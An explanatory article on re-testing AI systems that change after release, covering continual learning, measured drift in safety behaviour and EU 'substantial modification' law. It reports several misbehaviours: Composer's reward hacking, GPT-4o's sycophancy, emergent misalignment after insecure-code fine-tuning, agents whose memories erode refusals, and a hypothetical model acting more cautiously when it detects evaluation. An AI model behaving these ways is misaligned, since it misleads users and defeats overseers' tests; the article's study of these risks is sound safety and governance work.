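# Re-testing and substantial modification of AI systems that change after release

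## What does it mean for an AI system to change after release?

Re-testing and substantial modification both concern artificial intelligence (AI) systems that no longer match the version somebody checked. Re-testing means running safety or performance tests again after a system has gone into use. Substantial modification is a term from product law, especially in the European Union, for a change after release that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects the product's compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the law can treat the product as a new one. Both have become more important because AI systems have begun to adapt to their users, while most testing still happens before release, on a version that testers expect to stay the same.

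### From training to release

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is made up of a vast number of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. Everything the model learns in training is stored in these weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little, over enormous amounts of text, until the network's outputs become useful. Further training, often with human ratings of the answers, then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do.

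Developers then stop adjusting the weights, partly because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. If every user's feedback altered the weights, hostile users could also easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training by accident. So the usual order is to train, freeze, evaluate and then deploy, as Fazl Barez sets out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Evaluation tests what a system can do and how it tends to behave, and the evaluated version is the baseline for comparing later ones.

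Developers do most of this testing themselves. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), hold long conversations with the model, set it to work as an agent that uses software tools, and hire people to attack it (red-teaming). According to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, developers also test versions without the safety training and versions with extra training, partly to learn what a determined customer could turn the model into. The results go into a document called a model card or system card, which Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes as standard practice for major releases. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some models, for instance on whether a model gives real help towards a biological weapon. Regulated products such as medical devices also go through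 conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Either the manufacturer or an independent assessor carries it out, depending on the product.

The developer, the institute and the assessor all examine a particular version at a particular time. Their findings hold as long as the customer gets that version.

### Four levels of adaptation

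Continual learning means that a deployed system adapts automatically to its experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the adaptation is stored, and contrast them with a frozen system, which does not adapt.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A translation tool that handles every sentence separately |
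| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that gives short answers for the rest of a chat after one request |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory of a user's job and diet |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | A social-media feed that keeps adjusting to what people watch |

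At the in-context level, a system changes through its context window, the text that the model takes in before it produces each answer. Earlier turns of a conversation stay in that window, so they affect later turns. A storage-based system also writes facts or instructions to a file or database and puts them back into the window in a later session. The model's weights stay the same in both cases. The parameter-based level includes systems that rearrange their own components, but its most important form is weight updates in use, in which the model's weights change after release.

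A system can combine these mechanisms. A chatbot with memory, for example, learns both in context and through storage. Storage and weights can also adapt separately for each user or centrally for everybody. This matters a good deal to testers because central learning produces one changed system, while individual learning produces many. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that individual learning produces at least as many models as there are users.

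Pacchiardi and colleagues use notation to express the difference between frozen systems and those that change. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, consisting of its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from the probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, $z_{0,0}$, so the answer depends only on the question and chance. In any other system, the distribution of answers to the same question can change over time or differ between users. A test before release samples answers only from the states that the testers set up, and there may be many others.

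Barez uses "continual learning" more narrowly, for changes to the weights only. He explicitly excludes memory, because an operator who finds something harmful in a memory store can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a set of weights. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, since a developer who has kept an earlier copy of the weights can restore it, although the model then loses everything it has learned since. For testing, the broader sense that includes memory is more useful, because a system with a year of notes about its user may behave quite differently from the one that was tested, even if its weights haven't changed.

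### Changes that somebody decides on

Many changes to AI systems after release do not involve continual learning. A developer may release a new version. A customer may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. A company may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It may also connect the model to email or a payment system, or loosen a safeguard such as a filter that blocks certain answers. Only some of these changes alter the model's weights, but any of them can change what the system does. For example, a model that could only describe a bank transfer can make one after someone gives it a tool for doing so.

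New versions and user-initiated fine-tuning are deliberate changes, so someone knows their date and could have run a test first. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore exclude them from continual learning, which goes on by itself as the system gains experience.

The same component can change deliberately or through automatic learning. An engineer can edit an agent's instruction file, and the agent can also learn by adding a line to that file after it fails a task. The resulting file may be identical, but when the agent makes the change, there is no obvious moment at which anybody would think of testing.

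### What "it passed the test" comes to mean

Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate both ways of working. Before release, evaluators test whether it will write malware (it refuses and explains why), whether it can help exploit known security holes (it helps a little, with warnings) and whether it writes secure code by default (it does). CodeBot passes and is released. Six months later, a customer hears that it passed and wants to know how far to rely on that result.

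If CodeBot does not change after release, its test result stays valid until the developer releases a second version, which the developer then tests.

Barez's example goes straight from here to changing weights, but it extends easily to the levels between. If CodeBot adapts only in context, then by the two-hundredth turn of a long session it is working from a large amount of text that no evaluator gave it. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current language models lose accuracy in very long contexts, and that their guardrails can weaken enough over a conversation for users to get around them. The test result then covers only fresh sessions and sessions roughly like the ones the evaluators tried, though closing the window returns CodeBot to its baseline.

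CodeBot can change after release if it keeps notes between sessions. One team's notes include the claim that everyone on the team is a security professional and finds warnings annoying, and that note is in the context window at the start of every session. The model passed its test, but nobody tested it with the note. Other teams have different notes, so a single test result now has to cover many slightly different systems. If the notes are in plain language, a person can at least read them.

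If CodeBot uses weight updates, its weights change as programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Barez describes several ways this could go wrong without any attack. CodeBot might pick up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might come to refuse less, because users who push back against a refusal usually have honest purposes and are happier when it complies. Or it might learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere, so even a new test would be misleading. Once the weights have changed, the original test result describes a past version. A government institute has the same problem when it tests model M but the public uses M′, then M″.

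These thought experiments show that drift (movement of a system's behaviour or performance away from its baseline) is possible, but not how fast it happens. Researchers have measured drift in some related settings. Barez says that an evaluation of such a system has a "half-life". The image is good, but a half-life is a known rate of decay, and nobody can yet state one for CodeBot. An update might leave its refusals unchanged, so the old result may still be true after the first update, but it is unconfirmed.

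### What is in use in December 2026

Learning by storing information is now an ordinary feature of consumer AI systems. When ChatGPT's memory arrived in April 2024, it mostly saved things that users asked it to remember, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统*, 2026). A year later OpenAI added a background process, "Dreaming", that selects what to keep from past chats without being asked. The version OpenAI announced in June 2026 also revises memories over time. It went first to paying users in the United States, with free users to follow within weeks (Gangwar, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, 2026). Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has an "auto memory" that takes notes on users' preferences and feedback (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*).

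An AI system can keep notes without getting better at a job. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. As of July, the researchers had seen little evidence that the systems learned from the experience.

Weights that change through use are rarer, and the best-documented case is Tab, a model from the coding company Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. In their simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance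 of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, or $p - 0.25$. That is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor updates the model frequently because its training method needs data from the current version. Each adjustment creates a new version, so Cursor has to release it to users and collect new data before adjusting the model again. At the time of the post, releasing a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

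Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, at the end of which the company runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and deploys it only if it finds no significant regression. Composer has also needed monitoring. At one point the model learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing any, and its rate of editing began to fall. Cursor caught this and changed the reward.

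Composer's updates are better described as a very fast series of controlled releases than as continual learning. The lessons come automatically from users, and no person picks them one by one, but the weights stay fixed between checkpoints, everyone using a given checkpoint gets the same weights, and the developer can decline to release it. Rules written for a new version every few months are still hard to apply, since a five-hour cycle leaves little time for outside testers. Even so, Composer is very different from CodeBot, whose weights change during use with no approval at any step.

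Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use in the way a human brain does. A year later this still appears to be true of the large laboratories' public products, though companies don't always reveal how they update their models. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) opens by stating that language models are trained once, frozen and deployed.

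Smaller companies are trying to be the first to build models that keep learning after release. Engram, which launched publicly in 2026 with $98 million in funding, trains models on a customer's own information so that they contain knowledge about the organisation before anyone asks a question. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* listed its work with the software company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as in development in August, and its Microsoft 365 work as a pilot. Engram's founders imagine everyone having a model that is "always training", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Another company, Noeri, advertises business AIs that "keep learning from real work", but its marketing doesn't specify how much of that learning changes the weights. Microsoft (2026) advised developers in June to start with the cheaper kind of learning,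 which leaves the weights unchanged, and to change them only when the results justify the cost.

Research has gone further than products. Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the means to run itself. The model identified where it was failing and edited the weights responsible, without ordinary training. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems, in a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Over the first eight sessions of successive edits, its accuracy only rose. In those sessions, the model submitted an edit only when its own tests supported it.

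## How far can a system move from its test results?

Most of what researchers know about drift comes from retesting systems after a single, deliberate retraining. Far fewer studies follow a system that learns by itself, and those mostly take place in a laboratory. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this, citing one-off training as the nearest analogue when they argue that memory and weight updates could go wrong.

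The results fall into four groups. A system can lose a safeguard, such as its habit of refusing harmful requests. A trait that training encouraged in one setting can spread to other settings. A system can also gain an ability, or lose one. Safeguards and traits concern what a system tends to do, while abilities concern what it can do. People easily mistake a change in tendencies for a change in abilities, or the reverse, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023.

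### GPT-4 in 2023: worse, or just different?

By the summer of 2023, many users felt that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions on identical questions. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of random guessing. The share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. The share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%, and the share of opinion-poll questions on which it gave a view fell from 98% to 22%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on primes, from 50% to 76%.

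Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that none of this showed a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that developers don't repeat for a model already in use. They do regularly fine-tune the model, which mostly changes its behaviour by bringing out some capabilities and suppressing others. GPT-4, for instance, had begun to add formatting marks that stopped its programs from running. The prime test had a worse problem, because the researchers had at first used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that neither model was doing the arithmetic, since the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite".

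Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the figures of 84% and 51% come from this fairer version. But they drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may therefore have used such a shortcut, though the score doesn't prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed the easy numbers from their own test. The revised programming results support the critics, since with the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. James Zou, one of the three researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

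The distinction is only partly reassuring for anyone relying on a safety test, because much of what safety tests measure, including refusals, is behaviour. If fine-tuning can change behaviour this much in three months without changing capabilities, it can also bring out a dangerous capability that earlier training had suppressed.

### Safeguards lost in one round of training

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

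OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the model. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Expert testers talked to the model. A small group of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

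The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

Part of the problem was that the training and the A/B test used similar measures. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A test that measures user approval is a poor way to catch a model that has learned to seek it. OpenAI also suspected an interaction between several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have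 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became, so the case doesn't show how far GPT-4o moved. The change was a deliberate update, with a launch date and a previous version to restore. Still, some of the reward came from ordinary users, so a similar problem could arise in systems that learn from approval automatically.

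Customers can also weaken a safeguard without meaning to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes this to safety training being stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, with nothing to protect it from later training. The size of the loss varies. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 result in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every answer.

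This loss can be reduced. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that training examples with high gradients, which call for large changes to the weights, do much more damage than others. They pull a model back towards its state before safety training. When the researchers left these examples out, models from several families kept substantially more of their safety behaviour over a series of new tasks and still learned the tasks competitively.

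*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes another approach, which protects the internal patterns that support refusal while the rest of the model adapts. Models trained this way resisted attacks about as well as the originals. These are the most encouraging results on continued training, but researchers controlled the training in both cases. A company that lets a model learn from live conversations would have to apply such protections automatically, to material nobody has read.

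### Safeguards lost in agents that learn from their work

The closest evidence on learning during use comes from experiments with agents that keep notes, write tools or train themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for cases where this learning goes wrong without anyone intending it.

The researchers' most striking result came from changing only an agent's memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through a collection of real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that might help later, while its weights stayed the same. When the researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, it refused 54.4% of them, compared with 99.4% without the notes. The share of requests on which it succeeded in doing the harmful thing rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This rise was less than half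 as large as the fall in refusals because not every attempt worked.

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the starting level.

Automatic changes to an agent's workflow had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let a program search for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The program chose one that generated three answers and combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the change seemed harmless. The final step tended to favour more detailed answers, which could be more harmful when the request was harmful.

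The same researchers measured how quickly safety declined. In models that updated their weights by training on coding tasks they set themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In a customer-service agent with a memory, it held steady for 50 rounds of simulated conversations but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the exact shape of the curve is unreliable. But one experience was apparently enough to cause the collapse, and the average pace of earlier change would not have predicted it.

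Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a more controlled version of the memory experiment. Their agents first did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and stored what they had learned. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks. Here are the percentages of harmful tasks that five of the seven models carried out:

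| Model | Web tasks, before memory | Web tasks, after | Household tasks, before memory | Household tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

All seven models got worse on these tests and on a third, where the rises were smaller, about 2 to 7 percentage points.

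Long inputs can themselves make a model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether length was the cause. They removed the memories and padded the agent's instructions to the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, compared with 37% originally and 51% when it used a memory that grew during the test. So the content of the memories mattered. They were records of completing tasks, and seem to have made the agents more likely to act when they should have declined. Retrieving more memories at once made the problem worse.

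The researchers read through the cases in which a safe response had become an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of those from the household test, depending on the model, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that it could complete a task it had previously failed. Because some of the original safety came from incompetence, a developer who sees a low rate of harm before release would want to know how much of that low rate is due to refusals. An agent that fails at a harmful task may complete it once it becomes more capable.

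Zhao and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture, in which agents received harmful requests while they were learning. Memories of refusing these requests largely held back the rise in harmful behaviour, the closest these memory experiments come to learning that leaves safety intact. But the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse.

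The agents in these experiments used research memory systems rather than commercial products, and consumer memory features may select and use notes quite differently. The longest runs lasted around 800 steps, and GPT-4o judged the safety results in Zhao's experiments. The experiments also don't test the hypothetical scenario in which CodeBot's weights change because honest users keep arguing with its refusals.

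### Traits that spread

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The change was harmless, but it is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, whose instructions called for playful language.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI found that the reward for sounding nerdy also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers without those words to the same problems.

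More importantly, mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy ones. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to stop it from mentioning them.

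The spread happened through OpenAI's own training, over several model generations. Nobody had a reason to test for goblins before release, and testing only the Nerdy personality would have missed the spread.

A more disturbing example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests where every answer contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the holes. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and talked about taking over the world.

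On 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, 6% of the model's answers were misaligned, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out. The figure people usually remember, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Even 6% is remarkable for a model whose training examples were all about code. A comparison model trained on secure code didn't show the effect. In the original tests, a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes didn't show it either, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

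Later work has made the effect look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reported that alignment fell in all four of its models, but the two open ones have 235 billion and 397 billion parameters, which fits the same pattern. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A developer who saves and tests versions during training may therefore be able to stop in time, but a system that learns in use has no obvious point at which to stop.

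But a model that does well on the standard questions after such training may still be misaligned in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers formatted like code, 25% were misaligned. With the same instructions and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% were. Training the model afterwards on 10,000 harmless examples cleaned up its answers to the standard questions, but it still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. The "educational" model, tested again in a version based on GPT-4.1, also misbehaved when the questions resembled its training prompts.

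Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small and artificial, and it covers only one-off fine-tuning. Still, their results are a strong argument against only re-running the old tests. A changed model can pass those tests because its new behaviour appears only in situations like the ones it learned from.

### Abilities gained and lost

Agents that learn are supposed to improve, so some movement away from the baseline is intended. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured gains and losses separately. Their agents performed simulated trading tasks and updated their notes or skills after each one, while the underlying model stayed the same. At every stage, the researchers froze a copy of the notes and tested it on tasks that the agent couldn't learn from.

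The best skill-learning method scored 1.60 points higher than a non-learning agent on new tasks of a familiar kind. The gain shrank to 0.54 points when the researchers also changed how the market data looked or which opponents the agent faced.

To measure forgetting, they gave an agent two lessons on one kind of market and then three on other kinds. If $Y_2$ is its score on the first kind after two lessons and $Y_5$ its score after all five, the loss is

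$$L = \max(0,\; Y_2 - Y_5).$$

The formula counts falls and ignores rises, so even an agent that learns nothing will show some average loss by chance. Lin and colleagues therefore subtracted the loss of a non-learning agent. By this measure, eight of the nine methods forgot less than the non-learning agent, so new learning mostly did not reduce the old ability.

The exception, a method called SkillOpt, lost an average of 0.53 points more than the non-learning agent. In the worst tenth of cases, the difference was 5.2 points. That tenth contributes 0.52 points to the average, so it accounts for practically all the extra forgetting. An evaluator who tested a handful of copies could easily miss that the agent had become much worse for a minority of users.

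Agents can also gain abilities by writing tools and saving them for later. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be risky when reused in the second. On average, agents carried out 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool had a security flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. The study did not compare them with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so the figure is stronger evidence of a hazard than of a change from a baseline.

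There is less evidence from real products. Cursor's frequently retrained coding model, Composer, improved slightly through live use. According to daily.dev, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit its reward system by producing broken tool calls (failed instructions to other software) to avoid a penalty. Both figures measure usefulness, and they don't show whether the model's refusals changed or whether it became better at anything dangerous.

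None of these studies measured how often harmful drift happens in everyday use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again.

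## When does a change make a new product under EU law?

A company that finds its AI system has drifted must also determine whether it is still legally the product that passed assessment. In the European Union, this depends on whether the change was a substantial modification. If so, the system counts as a new product and needs a new assessment. Otherwise, the old assessment stands, even if the system now behaves somewhat differently. The test comes from the law on machines and other physical goods, and in 2024 it became part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

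### A test that began with physical goods

EU product law focuses on when a company first supplies a product on the EU market. By then, the manufacturer must have shown that the product meets the legal requirements. Owners may later repair it, upgrade it or convert it to another use, so regulators need a way to decide when such changes make it a new product.

The European Commission gave three criteria in the 2022 edition of its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules that has no binding force. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, sets them out. A changed product is a new product if all of these are true:

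1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. It now poses a different kind of hazard, or a greater risk, judged by the EU legislation that applies to it.
3. Somebody makes the changed product available to others or, where the law covers this, puts it into service.

Whether a change makes a new product under EU law depends on how its risks compare with those already assessed. How much of the original product remains hardly matters. Suppose a workshop owns a bench saw. Fitting a new blade of the same kind is maintenance. Fitting a motor that doubles the speed changes the saw's performance and makes flying fragments more dangerous, so the saw becomes a new product once somebody sells it or puts it into service. But if the manufacturer had planned for the faster motor and covered it in the original risk assessment, the saw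 would legally remain the same product.

Under the Blue Guide's parallel test for software, an update can count as maintenance, like a repair, if it does not affect the product's compliance with the rules. This test works well for conventional programs, where an engineer can often tell which functions an update affects, but less well for neural networks. After fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, GPT-4o gave alarming answers about subjects unrelated to code. A company therefore needs to test a retrained model before it can say that the update was only maintenance.

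### The definition in the AI Act

The AI Act applies the idea to high-risk systems. These are AI systems that are safety components of certain regulated products, are such products themselves, or have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

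Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after release that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, contains the current wording.

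Research and testing before release fall outside the Act, but testing in real-world conditions does not. Suppose a vendor tests a new ranking model on one in ten job applicants. CERRE points out that a regulator could regard this either as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system, which could require a new conformity assessment before the experiment starts. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested on real people if there is a testing plan, registration, official oversight and informed consent. An ordinary A/B test, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o, meets few of these conditions.

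**Not foreseen.** The provider writes the first assessment, so it has a good deal of control over which changes count as foreseen. But a company may know it will retrain a model every year and have little idea of what the retraining will do. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for setting limits in advance on how far fine-tuning will shift a model's behaviour. They doubted that anyone would develop one soon. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider determined the changes in advance.

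One test is whether a change has affected the system's compliance with the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Pacchiardi and colleagues take "affected" to mean, roughly, that the system fails to comply. CERRE also includes changes after which a system meets the requirements "to a different degree".

Both readings have problems. If only outright failure counts, the rule adds little, because a high-risk system that breaks the requirements is unlawful whether or not anybody modified it. The provider would also have to run the tests before knowing whether a new assessment was due. But if any difference in degree counts, almost every retraining qualifies, because accuracy is unlikely to stay exactly the same for every group of people. CERRE's suggested criteria deal with this by counting only changes that "significantly"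 affect performance, bias or robustness, but the definition doesn't contain the word "significantly".

The Act's preamble tends to support the wider reading. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, says a system should count as new whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples. These examples are odd for AI, because a model can give the same answers on a different operating system, while further training on the same computer can change it a great deal. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

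Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements all help to define that purpose. A provider could therefore widen a system's purpose through a new brochure, without changing the code. However, it is unclear whether a new brochure is "a change to an AI system", as the definition of substantial modification requires.

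### What has to happen after a substantial modification

Under Article 43(4), the modified system must go through a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same deployer and nobody intends to supply it to anyone else. The AI Act is stricter here than the Blue Guide's third criterion might suggest, which makes sense because many AI systems change while the same customer is using them.

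A new assessment does not have to repeat all the earlier work. According to CERRE, the Blue Guide requires new tests and new or updated documentation only for aspects that the modification has affected. If a recruitment vendor redesigns the screen on which managers read the results, it may have to reassess human oversight but could reasonably keep its old accuracy figures. A vendor that has retrained the model will find it much harder to tell what remained unaffected, and could well have to rerun many of the old tests to find out.

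For every use listed in Annex III except biometrics (such as face recognition), the provider assesses the system itself, without an outside inspector, under a procedure called internal control. The provider therefore decides whether its change was substantial and, if so, whether the changed system passes. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules and may later disagree with the provider.

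A later assessment won't necessarily catch a mistake, either. Certificates from independent assessors, known as notified bodies, last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. A company that assesses its own recruitment system receives no certificate, so it has no expiry date to prompt a new assessment. It must keep monitoring the system in use, but Article 43 doesn't require another assessment unless someone identifies a substantial modification.

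### How other EU laws define it

Several other EU laws have their own definitions of substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation covers industrial and other machines. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products where more specific EU safety rules don't, and its test is in Article 13.

| Law | What makes a change substantial | Must it be unforeseen? | Main duties apply from |
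|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the assessed purpose | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | It creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and calls for certain new protective measures | Yes | January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the assessed purpose | The definition has no such condition | December 2027 |
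| General Product Safety Regulation | It affects safety and changes the hazard or increases the risk; changes that consumers make for their own use don't count | Yes | December 2024 |

Under the machinery and general safety rules, a change must increase the danger or create a different one to make a new product. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act base the test on compliance, so on their wording a change might count without making anything more dangerous. The difference may be smaller in practice. CERRE reports that the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act also made the test depend on whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, for instance by opening a new route of attack.

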